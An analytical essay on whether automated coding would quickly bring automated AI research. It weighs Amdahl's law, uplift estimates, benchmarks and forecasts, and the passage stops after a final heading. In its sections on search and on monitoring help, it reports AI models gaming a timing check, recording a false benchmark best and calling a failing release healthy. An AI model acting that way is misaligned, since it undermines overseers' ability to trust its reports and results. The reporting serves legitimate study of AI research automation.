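# Would automating coding soon bring the automation of AI research?

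## What AI researchers do and what automating coding would mean

Automating AI research means using AI systems to do the scientific and engineering work that produces better AI systems. The computer scientist I. J. Good discussed the idea in 1964, when he predicted that a machine more intelligent than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". The idea stayed speculative for decades and became practical when companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI began using their own models to build the next ones. At some companies, AI systems now write most of the code.

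Writing code is only part of AI research. Somebody also has to decide what to try, set up a fair test and interpret the result. If AI systems took over all the coding at a leading company, they might take over these other tasks within months, or people might go on doing them for years. How long that takes matters for more than the researchers' jobs. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University. It warns that as more of the research is automated, people could understand and control less of it and have less time to react to the results.

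### One project, step by step

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn faster if its training text were ordered from easy to hard instead of randomly. The project is invented, but its steps are typical of AI research.

| Step | What happens | Coding? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a problem | The team decides to work on cheaper training and leaves other problems alone | No |
| Form an idea | A researcher proposes sorting the text by difficulty | No |
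| Design the experiment | She plans two small models, alike except for the order of the text, and picks a test to compare them | No |
| Write the code | An engineer writes a program that sorts the text and adapts the training software to it | Yes |
| Run it | Both models train for several days while the engineer watches for crashes | Yes, though most of the time goes on waiting for the chips |
| Debug | One run stalls; the engineer finds that the program fed in some passages twice, fixes it and restarts | Yes |
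| Interpret the result | The sorted model scores slightly better, and the researcher must judge whether the cause is the sorting, chance or some side effect | No |
| Decide what to do next | The team tries the idea on a larger model, changes it or drops it | No |

One pass through these steps rarely settles anything. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a companion to their scenario *AI 2027*, describe a typical month at an AI company in which most of the computing power goes into one big training run and several teams share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week, with still smaller runs in between to catch errors. Ideas that work at one size are tested at the next, and a few end up in the big run. Theory seldom shows in advance which change will help. *When Decades Become Days*, a commentary on the scenario, describes choosing experiments as a hit-and-miss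 process in which even people with a reputation for picking well often fail.

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the work into experiment implementation (coding up, running and monitoring experiments) and experiment selection (having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results). Toner and colleagues similarly distinguish the job of research engineer from that of research scientist. The division is not always clear, since Toner and colleagues count the analysis of results as mostly engineering but assign the interpretation of unexpected results to the scientist. In the example, computing the two scores is easy to hand over, but it takes much more judgment to notice that the sorted text also contained shorter passages, which might explain the better score.

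A real company also does much that the example leaves out. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, lists more than sixty tasks in six categories, including keeping large clusters of chips running and serving finished models to customers. Epoch AI rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement). Its staff call the ratings subjective and warn that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like present-day research, in which case a list of human tasks would be the wrong thing to track.

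### The milestones and what lies between them

An automated coder (AC) is an AI system that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model, imagines a present-day project with all its human coders removed and 5 percent of its computing power available to the AI system. The system is an AC if the project moves as fast as it would with human coders and no AI.

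A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can do all AI research and development, with judgment equal to the best human researcher's. It must qualify as an AC and, using 1 percent of the company's computing power, match the judgment of a research staff in which everyone is as skilled as the best researcher.

Forecasts from early 2025 used a stricter coding milestone, the superhuman coder (SC). Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition, a company using 5 percent of its computing power could run 30 times as many copies of the system as it had human researchers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. The definition covered implementing experiments and left ideas and priorities to humans. Their definition of SAR at the time included the same requirements for speed and number of copies, but the newer one does not.

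Forecasts made with the two sets of definitions therefore measure different intervals. With an SC, the interval starts with an enormous surplus of coding labour, while an AC need only match the human staff it replaces. Under either set, the interval cannot be negative, because coding is part of AI research and a system that can do all of the research can also do the coding. The interval could be zero if coding turned out to be the last skill that AI systems acquire.

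An AC may still lack research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from results. Researchers use strategic taste to decide which problem to work on, and tactical taste to decide which experiment to run and what its result means. The team in the example used strategic taste when it chose to work on cheaper training. The researcher would use tactical taste if she suspected the short passages and designed a second run to check.

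Forecasting models represent all this with one number, the value a team gets per experiment. If one team learns something useful from every third run and another from every tenth, the first learns as much from 30 runs as the second does from 100. Good taste therefore saves computing power, which is one reason forecasters care about it so much.

### Why instant coding would not mean instant research

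Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the gain from speeding up one part of a process while the rest stays as it was. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Take a project of 100 hours, 60 of them coding. Make the coding ten times faster and it needs 6 hours; the other 40 remain, so the project takes 46 hours and runs about 2.2 times as fast. Make the coding instant and the project still takes 40 hours, a speed-up of 2.5 times. No further improvement in coding can raise that figure.

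If coding takes up 50 percent of researchers' time, automating it could at most double the speed of research. At 90 percent, the limit is a tenfold speedup, so disagreement about the share leads to large disagreement about what automating coding would do. Nobody has good figures for the share. Toner and colleagues found little research on what AI researchers' work consists of. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses 50 percent because that is roughly the median of what the people he asks find reasonable.

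The law also assumes that people go on working in the same way once coding is cheap, and they probably would not. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an SC would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster and algorithmic progress (getting more capability out of the same computing power) about 5 times faster. By Amdahl's law alone, that would require coding to be about four-fifths of the work. Their estimate comes from changes in how a company would run its experiments:

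- It could lend all its experiment computing power to the most urgent project for a while, because the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one ended (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times).
- It could redesign projects around smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times).
- It could catch bugs before a run and stop hopeless runs early (another 1.2 to 2 times).
- It could test more in each run (1.1 to 1.5 times).

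They also count a possible loss against these gains, since copies of one system would share the same blind spots. Multiplying the factors gives 5.8, which they lower to 5 and call a guess. It is a guess, because every factor is an intuition, and multiplying several generous intuitions soon gives a large number. When Kokotajlo and Lifland extended the same method to an SAR, they got a speed-up of 417 times, which they set aside as too high. Still, the mechanism is plausible, so a ceiling calculated from present working hours could be too low.

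### More code, researcher uplift and faster progress

Public discussion often confuses three quantities: the amount of code produced, the share that AI writes, and the speed-up for engineers. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls that "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code measure quantity over quality. The share of code that AI writes is no better a guide. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that nobody knows how to convert that share into a speed-up for engineers.

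Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI tools multiply a researcher's effective output. Kwa tries to infer it from the eightfold rise in code. He uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula in which output depends on several inputs and more of one can partly make up for a shortage of another. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helps only with coding, uplift is the code multiplier raised to the power of one half, which is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

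That is above the ceiling of 2 that Amdahl's law gives for a half share. Kwa argues that the ceiling can be exceeded because extra code must be able to make up for some of the other work, as when a researcher runs a broad set of tests instead of thinking longer about which one to run. If every piece of research needed code and other work in fixed proportion, researchers could finish at most twice as much research as before and would have no use for more than twice the code, but Anthropic's contributors produced eight times as much.

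The argument holds only if the new code is worth writing. Kwa concedes that AI may use more lines for the same job, and that people now write barely useful programs they would never have written by hand, some because it is fun. His central estimate of uplift, about 2.5, would fall to between 1.8 and 2.1 if AI-written code were 1.83 times as wordy and AI sped up routine code more than high-stakes code. The 1.83 figure comes from a small METR experiment in early 2025, and he does not trust it much. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, objects that no single metric can support such a firm view, and Kwa's own long list of caveats lends the objection some support.

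The interval between AC and SAR depends most on the acceleration of progress, the factor by which AI help speeds up improvement in AI capabilities. This is usually smaller than researcher uplift, because progress also depends on computing power, which does not increase just because researchers work faster. Kwa uses a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which raises the speed-up in labour to the power 0.55 to estimate the speed-up in research and development. Under this rule, an uplift of 2.8 makes research and development about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. The conversion is uncertain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a fourfold labour speed-up would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, while the rule Kwa uses would give about 2.1 for research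 and development.

In METR's review of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, staff using the company's strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, however, were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the self-ratings as very weak evidence. Staff had put little effort into their answers, and a gain in one person's productivity is not the same as a speed-up of the whole company.

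### Why experts disagree

At the CSET workshop, participants with strong views tended to expect either a rapid climb to full automation or slower progress that levels off early. Toner and colleagues found that they often talked past each other because they pictured the process differently. Some pictured each gain in automation speeding up the next, with obstacles overcome soon after they appear. In a more pessimistic version of this picture, automation keeps spreading, but each round of research yields too little to drive another. Other participants thought in terms of Amdahl's law, with a few hard-to-automate tasks limiting overall progress. Still others expected the work itself to grow, as AI takes over some tasks and researchers discover that further progress needs new kinds of human contribution.

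New evidence only partly helps to decide between these views. When AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress could see a deep limit, while people who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools that somebody would soon fix. A rising share of automated tasks is just as ambiguous, because it may keep rising or may stop once AI has automated the tasks that are easiest to specify and check.

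Existing benchmarks don't cover the parts of AI research where the dispute is sharpest. Toner and colleagues describe the work as a ladder with four rungs: engineering, conducting experiments, forming ideas, and strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of benchmarks for the lower two rungs but none for the upper two. They warn that data on the upper rungs may not appear until shortly before full automation, and suggest watching how quickly AI systems climb from each rung to the next.

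The dispute is easier to work through when divided into three main positions on what limits AI research. On the engineering view, most of the research is implementation, so an AC would already do most of the work and an SAR would follow soon. On the judgment view, taste is the scarce skill, and coding ability does not supply it. The researchers interviewed for Owen (2024), *Automation of AI R&D*, also thought engineering would be easier to automate than generating ideas. On the compute view, the supply of computing power for experiments limits how fast research can go. Five researchers from leading AI companies, interviewed for *Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress*, thought compute would probably remain a bottleneck even if a company had 900 times as much intellectual labour.

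## The case for a short step: most of the work is engineering

The engineering view rests on the claim that AI researchers spend most of their time building, running and fixing software, and only rarely have brilliant ideas.

Dean Ball made this case in February 2026 in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He asks readers to accept that AI research consists of jobs such as optimising software, designing and testing experiments, and building interfaces for users. He says a great deal of that work is "essentially reducible to the engineering of software". He also asks readers to accept that AI models are reaching quite high levels of human competence, and that AI companies are telling the truth about their plans and about how much of their code AI writes. From these premises he concludes that automated research "of some form or another" will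 happen soon.

Ball assumes the claim about software because he regards the debate over AI capabilities as largely settled. But his list of jobs includes designing experiments, and people who think judgment is scarce would not call that software engineering. He also allows that automation might only speed up the kind of progress AI is already making, especially if each further gain takes far more computing power than the last.

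### Clark's argument

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, presents the evidence that Ball leaves out in his May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research*. He begins by observing that AI systems are software and that AI has become very good at writing software. AI also works alone for longer than it used to. METR estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Clark gives about 30 seconds for 2022, 4 minutes for 2023, 40 minutes for 2024, 6 hours for 2025 and 12 hours for early 2026. He argues that much of a researcher's work, such as cleaning a dataset or launching an experiment, comes in pieces shorter than that.

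His next premise is that AI systems are acquiring research skills as well as coding skills. He relies on a set of benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the AI system must do | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Fix real problems in existing software | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (2026) |
| CORE-Bench | Run a published paper's code and reproduce its results | About 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
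| MLE-Bench | Compete offline in 75 machine-learning contests | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| PostTrainBench | Fine-tune a small model to do better on a given test | – | 25–28%, against 51% for human teams (April 2026) |

Clark concedes that every benchmark has flaws and asks readers to look at the trend across all of them, but the benchmarks share some flaws. Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, points out in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025) that AI companies treat popular benchmarks as training goals and pay for practice data almost identical to the tests. A steep rise in scores on a benchmark therefore partly reflects how hard the companies worked on that one test. Of the four benchmarks, PostTrainBench is the closest to these companies' own work, and human teams still scored about twice as high on it as the AI systems did.

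Clark's last premise is that most of the work in AI research is engineering. Every few years somebody has an idea that changes the field, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Between such ideas, researchers take a system that works, make it bigger, fix what breaks and make it bigger again, which Clark calls "meat and potatoes" engineering. An AI system without much creativity could therefore still improve itself, though more slowly than one that had new ideas.

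He puts the chance that a leading model can train its own successor without human help at about 30 percent by the end of 2027 and 60 percent by the end of 2028. The first figure is lower because he thinks research needs some creativity, which AI has not yet shown in a major way. He sees mixed evidence in mathematics, where a team tried a Google model on about 700 open problems and got 13 solutions, one of which they found interesting.

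Clark also wrote that AI could already automate "vast swatches, perhaps the entirety, of AI engineering". On his figures, full automation would have an even chance of following within a little over two years. His company, Anthropic, was more cautious. Its April 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview judged that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research engineers or scientists, especially the senior ones. If that was right, the AC had not yet arrived, and Clark's dates imply a shorter gap between the AC and full automation. His milestone is also easier to reach than an SAR, since a model might train a successor by following known recipes without the judgment of the best researcher.

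Clark's case combines four arguments, and any of them could be right while the others are wrong:

- Engineering takes up most of researchers' time.
- Ideas are plentiful, and testing them is the bottleneck.
- Many cheap attempts can replace good selection.
- AI can speed up a laboratory by doing parts of the work, even if it is bad at whole projects.

### How researchers spend their time

The most detailed evidence on researchers' time is from 2024, before AI wrote most of the code anywhere. Owen interviewed eight researchers and engineers for an hour each. Four had worked on large language models at leading companies or on leading open-source models, and two of the eight were graduate students. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. Six called planning and forming hypotheses extremely important, but their descriptions suggested these took little time.

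Owen asked what would change if an AI agent could carry out a well-defined experiment on its own. One participant said it would automate 60 percent of their time, while another said it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Five leaned towards the first answer and three towards the second. The sceptics mostly thought real research depends on harder, more open-ended programming than the sample task.

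The two most optimistic participants expected that within five years agents would turn plain-language descriptions into finished experiments. By June 2026 Anthropic claimed that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment. If the claim is accurate, the optimists were right about engineering, and the progress came somewhat sooner than they expected. But all eight participants had also expected that during those five years automation would be limited to implementation, and people would still form the hypotheses and analyze the results.

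Even exact timesheets would not show what holds research up. Suppose a training run takes five days, and during that time the engineers spend four days writing the code for the next one. Coding takes up most of their week, but making it instant would not finish the project any sooner because they would still have to wait for the run.

Timesheets can also understate the value of automated coding. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody was going to spend that long on it, so it would never have appeared on a timesheet.

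The other difficulty is that a quick decision can determine the value of months of work. One of Owen's participants said that if you choose an unimportant topic, the rest of the project will be unimportant too. Another doubted that researchers trying something new could hand over the coding at all, because writing it themselves shows them every decision they will need to remember when something goes wrong. If so, some of the time that looks like engineering is really spent thinking.

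*Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress*, published by the research organisation Forethought in March 2025, reports a second set of interviews, held in March 2024, that were directly about speed. The five researchers estimated how fast AI would progress at the imaginary company with 900 times as much labour (30 digital copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast). In that scenario all the research is automated, so their estimates should be well above what they would expect from an AC.

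| Researcher | Overall pace of AI progress | Gain from having no bugs | Gain from better-designed experiments | Gain from using smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.05 times |
| 2 | About 3.3 times | 1.5 to 2 times | Less than from fixing bugs | More than from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 times at first, about 3 times over a longer stretch | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times | "Massively" faster |
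| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 1.05 times | 1.1 to 1.15 times | 1.15 to 1.2 times |

The first and third researchers' estimates for the same imaginary company differ by a factor of about ten. The fifth researcher's answers are hard to reconcile, because the three gains in the table and a further 5 percent for better use of staff and chips multiply to about 1.5 at most, well short of the same researcher's answer of 3 to 10. These are quick guesses by five people whom the interviewers already knew, so they support little beyond the view that research would go faster.

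### When many attempts can replace good selection

Anthropic reports that its staff now have far more ideas and initiatives than the company can pursue. This seems to favour the engineering view, because a system that tests ideas would be worth more than one that generates them, but it also makes it more important to choose the right ideas to test. Choosing well would stop mattering only if testing took so few resources that a company could try nearly everything. One of Forethought's interviewees said that work at his company was already waiting for computing power, and faster coding does not shorten that wait.

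Clark thinks AI systems can often find a good answer by searching for it. Much research consists of repeating an experiment with different settings. Intuition helps to pick the settings, but a program can vary them too. Whether that works depends on how much a test costs and what its result shows.

Suppose an expert is looking for ways to speed up a training program, and each test takes a few minutes on one chip, with a timer giving the result. If one in five of her ideas works and she tests ten a day, she finds two improvements. AI agents with much worse taste, whose ideas work only one time in fifty, would find 20 if they tested 1,000 a day. Occasional wrong results do little harm. If the test passes 5 percent of the useless ideas by chance and misses 20 percent of the useful ones, the agents end the day with 16 real improvements and 49 false ones. Retesting those 65 takes little extra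 time and leaves about 13 real improvements and two or three false ones.

Now suppose the company is looking for a training method that helps only large models, and it has enough chips for 20 tests on large models a year. The expert would find four good methods a year, while the agents would find two in five years, even if their code cost nothing.

The company could test on small models instead. Small experiments take mostly coding time, and one of Forethought's interviewees said that automating coding would allow many more of them. But he warned that some methods fail on small models and work on large ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4. Agents testing methods on small models could reject this one every time.

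Another interviewee suggested that the value of experiments follows a power law, with a few worth far more than the rest. That would favour running many of them. For example, if the chance that an experiment is worth more than *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*², running 100 times as many experiments makes the best result about ten times as valuable, though someone still has to recognise it.

Agents do not always look for real improvements, either. After optimising a program, Claude Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran the same code in the hope of a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although the program had not become faster and its own notes listed a stable median of about 7.58.

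Lambert goes further, arguing that trial and error on a narrow signal, such as a benchmark score, would not have given anyone the idea of training GPT-3. He also recalls that a small set of instruction-following data made his team's model better at mathematics, which he calls a lucky find. That example is weaker than he thinks, because agents that tried thousands of datasets and measured everything would make more such finds. The GPT-3 example is harder to answer, because someone first had to decide that a very expensive experiment was worth running.

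### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic has a test that closely resembles the search for faster code. Claude receives a program that trains a small language model on ordinary processors rather than specialised AI chips, and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of 2.9 times in May 2025. Later models reached 16.5 times in November, 30 times in February 2026 and about 52 times in April. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

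The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was, so the last two figures don't show that Claude is thirteen times as good as a researcher. A researcher with a month would presumably get well past 4 times. Anthropic also warns against reading the results as a speed-up of real training. Comparing successive models is more reliable, because they all started from the same code. In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a harder version that starts from already optimised code, on which Claude Opus 5 managed about 14 times and Claude Mythos 5 about 8.

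People had already chosen the goal, the program and the measure, so the task does not test whether a system can decide if faster code is worth having. It also does not test whether a system can handle the problems of running thousands of chips together or interpret a result that has several possible causes. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes the same criticism of research benchmarks in general, which cover narrow tasks with easily checked results.

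Even a simple measure can go wrong. In some runs, Claude Mythos Preview moved the computation outside the timed part of the program, which then only looked up the answer. Anthropic caught this with its checks and excluded those runs. In open-ended research, there may be no check for the relevant mistake.

So far, AI has been able to beat people at the kind of task in Anthropic's research suite without being able to do their jobs. By July, Claude Opus 5 exceeded the top human thresholds on all but two of those tasks, but Anthropic found that it was not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers. Anthropic also reported that AI was speeding up engineering much more than research judgment.

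### Help with parts of the work

The remaining argument does not depend on AI being good at whole projects. Daniel Paleka, in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, agrees that nobody really knows how to train a model to have taste, because evidence that an idea was good is rare and comes late. He still expects large gains from AI if it shortens the time between a researcher's idea and its result. AI could check code for suspicious logic, monitor experiments, alert researchers when one goes wrong and spot anomalies in the data.

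Paleka argues that companies can train models for these jobs with existing methods. They can generate many examples with known answers, for instance by planting bugs, or record what their own researchers type and train models to imitate it. Measuring how well AI completes whole projects would miss these gains.

The gains depend on whether researchers can trust the reports. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says the model monitored a software release and called it healthy after checking for only one kind of error, while about 77,000 errors of another kind accumulated. Anthropic also found that the model stated an unverified guess as fact in 41 of 886 sampled everyday uses. That is under 5 percent, but a researcher who can't tell which reports contain such guesses may have to check them all. One of Owen's participants raised the same problem in 2024, saying that if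 an agent reports that a new design failed, the researcher doesn't know whether to blame the design or the agent.

Speeding up one step of the work also creates backlogs at others. Anthropic's engineers now produce so much code that reviewing it has become a bottleneck. In April the company estimated that doubling its overall pace would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the fourfold gain its staff reported.

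Even if Paleka's argument is right, an SAR may not arrive soon. If getting from an AC to an SAR would take four years at the present pace, doubling the pace cuts that to two, but if it would take twenty years, doubling the pace still leaves ten.

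## The case for a long step: judgment is the scarce skill

People who expect a long interval between an AC and an SAR may agree that AI will soon do all the coding. They think coding was the easier part, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. There is no such check for deciding what to build or what a result means, so they expect AI systems to take much longer to learn these skills.

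### Many skills, and the slowest sets the pace

Steve Newman, a software engineer whose start-up became Google Docs, raised this objection to the scenario *AI 2027* in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). He adds up the scenario's own estimates and finds that people without AI tools or extra computing power would need well over a century to reach superintelligence. In the scenario, this work takes only a few years because AI multiplies the pace of research by 5 with an SC, by 25 with an SAR and eventually by 2,000. Gains that large are possible only if AI speeds up nearly every part of the work.

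Newman doubts that automating coding would soon automate AI research, because the research includes many tasks besides experiments, from cleaning data to checking models for safety, and he expects more to be added. Improving a model at legal analysis, for example, may require lawyers to judge its answers. If a company can't tell whether those answers are getting better, faster progress on other tasks won't help.

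He gives an example with 200 activities, each at least 0.1 percent of the work. AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40 and no better at the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1 percent of the work, so by Amdahl's law research can go at most 100 times as fast.

The scenario's answer is that even if implementation takes half of researchers' time, an AI system that is bad at implementation but superb at choosing experiments could still more than double the pace of research, because each experiment would be worth more. Newman accepts that good choices can make up for some weaknesses, but he expects AI to become good at choosing experiments well after it becomes good at implementation. In that case, AI would lack the most useful skill in the period right after coding is automated.

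Greenblatt replied that the milestones already allow for weak skills. An SAR must outdo human researchers at whatever would otherwise hold up the work, so none of Newman's ten activities would be left over once there is an SAR. Under the 2025 definition, it would also do them 30 times faster than people, which raises the ceiling in the example from 100 to 3,000. Newman had imagined many very fast AI researchers that choose poor experiments. Greenblatt answered that such systems would not be SARs, and that Newman really disagreed about how long it takes to get from an SC to an SAR, or about how much an SC would speed things up.

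Newman agreed in *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. He withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, and said he might raise his estimate of the time needed to reach each one.

Greenblatt's reply is correct, but the disagreement then becomes about when an SAR will arrive. Calling a system an SAR assumes that the problem Newman worries about is already solved. Until then, people still do whatever AI cannot, so Amdahl's law applies throughout the interval between AC and SAR. Greenblatt accepts that the law applies to an SC, though he doubts that it changes the forecast much.

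Lifland also replies that research taste is one fairly general skill. If so, AI systems would not have to master 200 activities one at a time. He asked Newman for examples of activities in which AI's abilities would not improve together, and Newman answered that he would first need a full account of what goes into building a model.

### The judgment that coding itself requires

Even coding takes judgment. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which helped write the *AI 2027* timeline forecast, expected the SC in 2033, while its co-authors expected it in 2028 or 2030. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch gives the example of speeding up a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip. The goal is very clear, but a team of agents must still decide which approach to try first, who does which part and how to combine the results.

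FutureSearch allowed 14.7 months for unforeseen difficulties on the way to an SC, while its co-authors allowed 4.3. FutureSearch considered communication among agents the most likely difficulty. They disagreed even more about projects with vague descriptions and no ready-made tests, for which FutureSearch allowed 18.3 months and its co-authors 4.5. Schwarz argues that if a job takes a person six months, developers may need about that long to produce training examples of it or to check an AI system's attempt.

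These delays all postpone the SC, but they don't lengthen the interval after it and may even shorten it. Lifland makes a similar observation and concludes that coding won't be automated long before AI research. Coding projects that take people months are also vague and offer few checks along the way. A system that can do them must have learned to work without clear feedback, as research requires.

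Lifland's argument is convincing for tactical judgment, since an AC has to replace the whole coding staff, including the people who plan long projects and divide up the work. It is weaker for strategic judgment, because a system might be able to carry out a three-month rewrite of the training software well but be unable to judge whether the rewrite was the best use of that time.

The argument also affects when to start measuring the interval. A system that writes nearly all the code while people plan it is not yet an AC. Measuring from when such a system appears will give a long interval, but part of it will be time that AI systems spend learning to code.

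### Cheap agents and easy results

Agents may also make research look more automated than it is, because they find the easy improvements first. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but reaches only the lower branches. In their model, the share of possible improvements that nobody has found yet is

λ · e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − λ) · e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ)

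Here λ is the share of improvements that agents can find, *x*ₕ and *x*ₐ are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ are the rates at which each finds improvements. Spending on agents appears only in the first term, so it doesn't contribute to the improvements that agents can't find.

Suppose agents can reach 60 percent of the improvements and search ten times as fast as people for the same money (*r*ₐ = 1 and *r*ₕ = 0.1 per week of spending). After five weeks, agents working alone would have found almost all of that 60 percent, while people working alone would have found 39 percent. After ten weeks, people would have found 63 percent, while the agents would still be at 60 even if there were twice as many of them.

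When people take over from the agents, they find the same proportion of the remaining improvements each week as they would have before. A new generation of agents therefore gives research a single jump, and then research returns to its old pace until a better generation arrives. In the usual forecasting models, by contrast, better AI raises the pace permanently.

Cunningham and Shetty find some support in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People devised Muon, a new method of adjusting the model during training, which cut the time by 21 percent. AI systems contributed two changes, which saved about 1.2 and 0.9 percent. These examples date from March 2026 or earlier, and later agents may well do better. Cunningham and Shetty's estimate of what agents can do is also loose, at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another.

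The model takes λ as given for each generation of agents, and the dispute is about how fast λ rises. Cunningham and Shetty point out that easy improvements alone could set off self-improvement, if there are enough of them for the gain in reach from each generation to the next to keep growing. Agents would then need only modest judgment to start the process.

Lambert is more pessimistic about adding agents. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that copies of similar models keep proposing similar solutions. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can direct 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He expects the final bottleneck to be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time to run experiments. The shortage of tasks might disappear if AI systems could assign the work themselves, but he thinks they lack the judgment to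 do that.

He also expects agents to do well at improving one score and much worse at balancing many. He estimates that over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things.

The economist Joshua Gans spent a year testing whether he could do research quickly using AI, with little human input. According to *More on vibe researching* (2026), he wrote many working papers, published a handful and called the experiment a failure. He concluded that as research gets easier to produce, human judgment about which questions are worth pursuing matters more. This is one person's experience, in a field with no quick way to test whether a paper is valuable.

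Weak judgment is therefore enough only for problems like the search for faster code, where tests are easy to run and their scores are informative, and it would not make a system an SAR. Anthropic argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never acquired good taste, because each researcher could direct far more work. But people would still choose the directions, possibly for years.

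### Why judgment is hard to train and measure

A model can practise coding on exercises that a computer marks in seconds, and training reinforces whatever worked. Research decisions give it much less to learn from. A team that chose to work on cheaper training might need a year to find out whether it chose well. The result would also depend on the quality of the code, the size of the models and luck, so the year would yield only one unreliable example to learn from.

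Good and bad choices can also look equally sensible when a researcher makes them. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI models choose between two directions at points in past projects. The average score was 62.3 percent when a deciding fact was already visible and 21 percent when finding out which direction was better took substantial further work. Guessing would have scored 25 percent.

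People get poor feedback too, and their judgment is unreliable. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had taken a detour, and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which was shown how each session ended, rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement, so the test shows that AI can avoid some human mistakes, not that it makes fewer mistakes overall.

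Human unreliability makes an average researcher easier to match, but an SAR has to match the best one. Greenblatt guesses that the median employee of an AI company is ten times worse at using computing power than the best. If he is right, a system could beat most of the staff and still be far from an SAR.

Researchers also sometimes discover what counts as success only after the work is done. Lambert notes that a model can score higher on accuracy without being more useful to the people who work with it. A training program that rewards accuracy would then teach an AI system to prefer the wrong project. Developers can address this by judging old decisions with hindsight, as Anthropic and Pan et al. both did, but this method can't evaluate directions that nobody tried.

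Training data is scarce as well. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* argues that the internet offers neither abundant examples nor reliable signals for questions such as what research to pursue. Published papers are a poor substitute because they mostly describe what worked and leave out abandoned ideas and failed runs. A model trained on them gets few examples of the bad choices it needs to recognise.

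AI companies can largely solve this problem because they keep records of their own failures. Pan and colleagues built their test from 3,809 recorded agent runs, including unsuccessful ones, and companies collect more such records as they delegate more work to agents. These records help less with strategic judgment, since even a large company makes only a few major choices of direction each year.

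The value of a research direction also depends on what other teams are doing. If one team has already found a way to halve the cost of training, a second team that finds the same method adds almost nothing. A choice that was excellent in 2023 may therefore be a bad example for a model to learn from now. Developers also can't rerun the history of the field to give a model practice, a difficulty Iyer also raises in *Does AI speed up research?* Human researchers face the same changing conditions, and an AI system that read the notes of every team at its company might follow them better than any person could, though it would still have to guess what rival companies were doing.

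Tests of research taste tend to leave out choosing which problems to work on. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) includes choosing problems in its definition of research taste, but its benchmark gives the AI system a fixed problem and measures how well it designs and interprets experiments.

### Lacking judgment now and lagging for years

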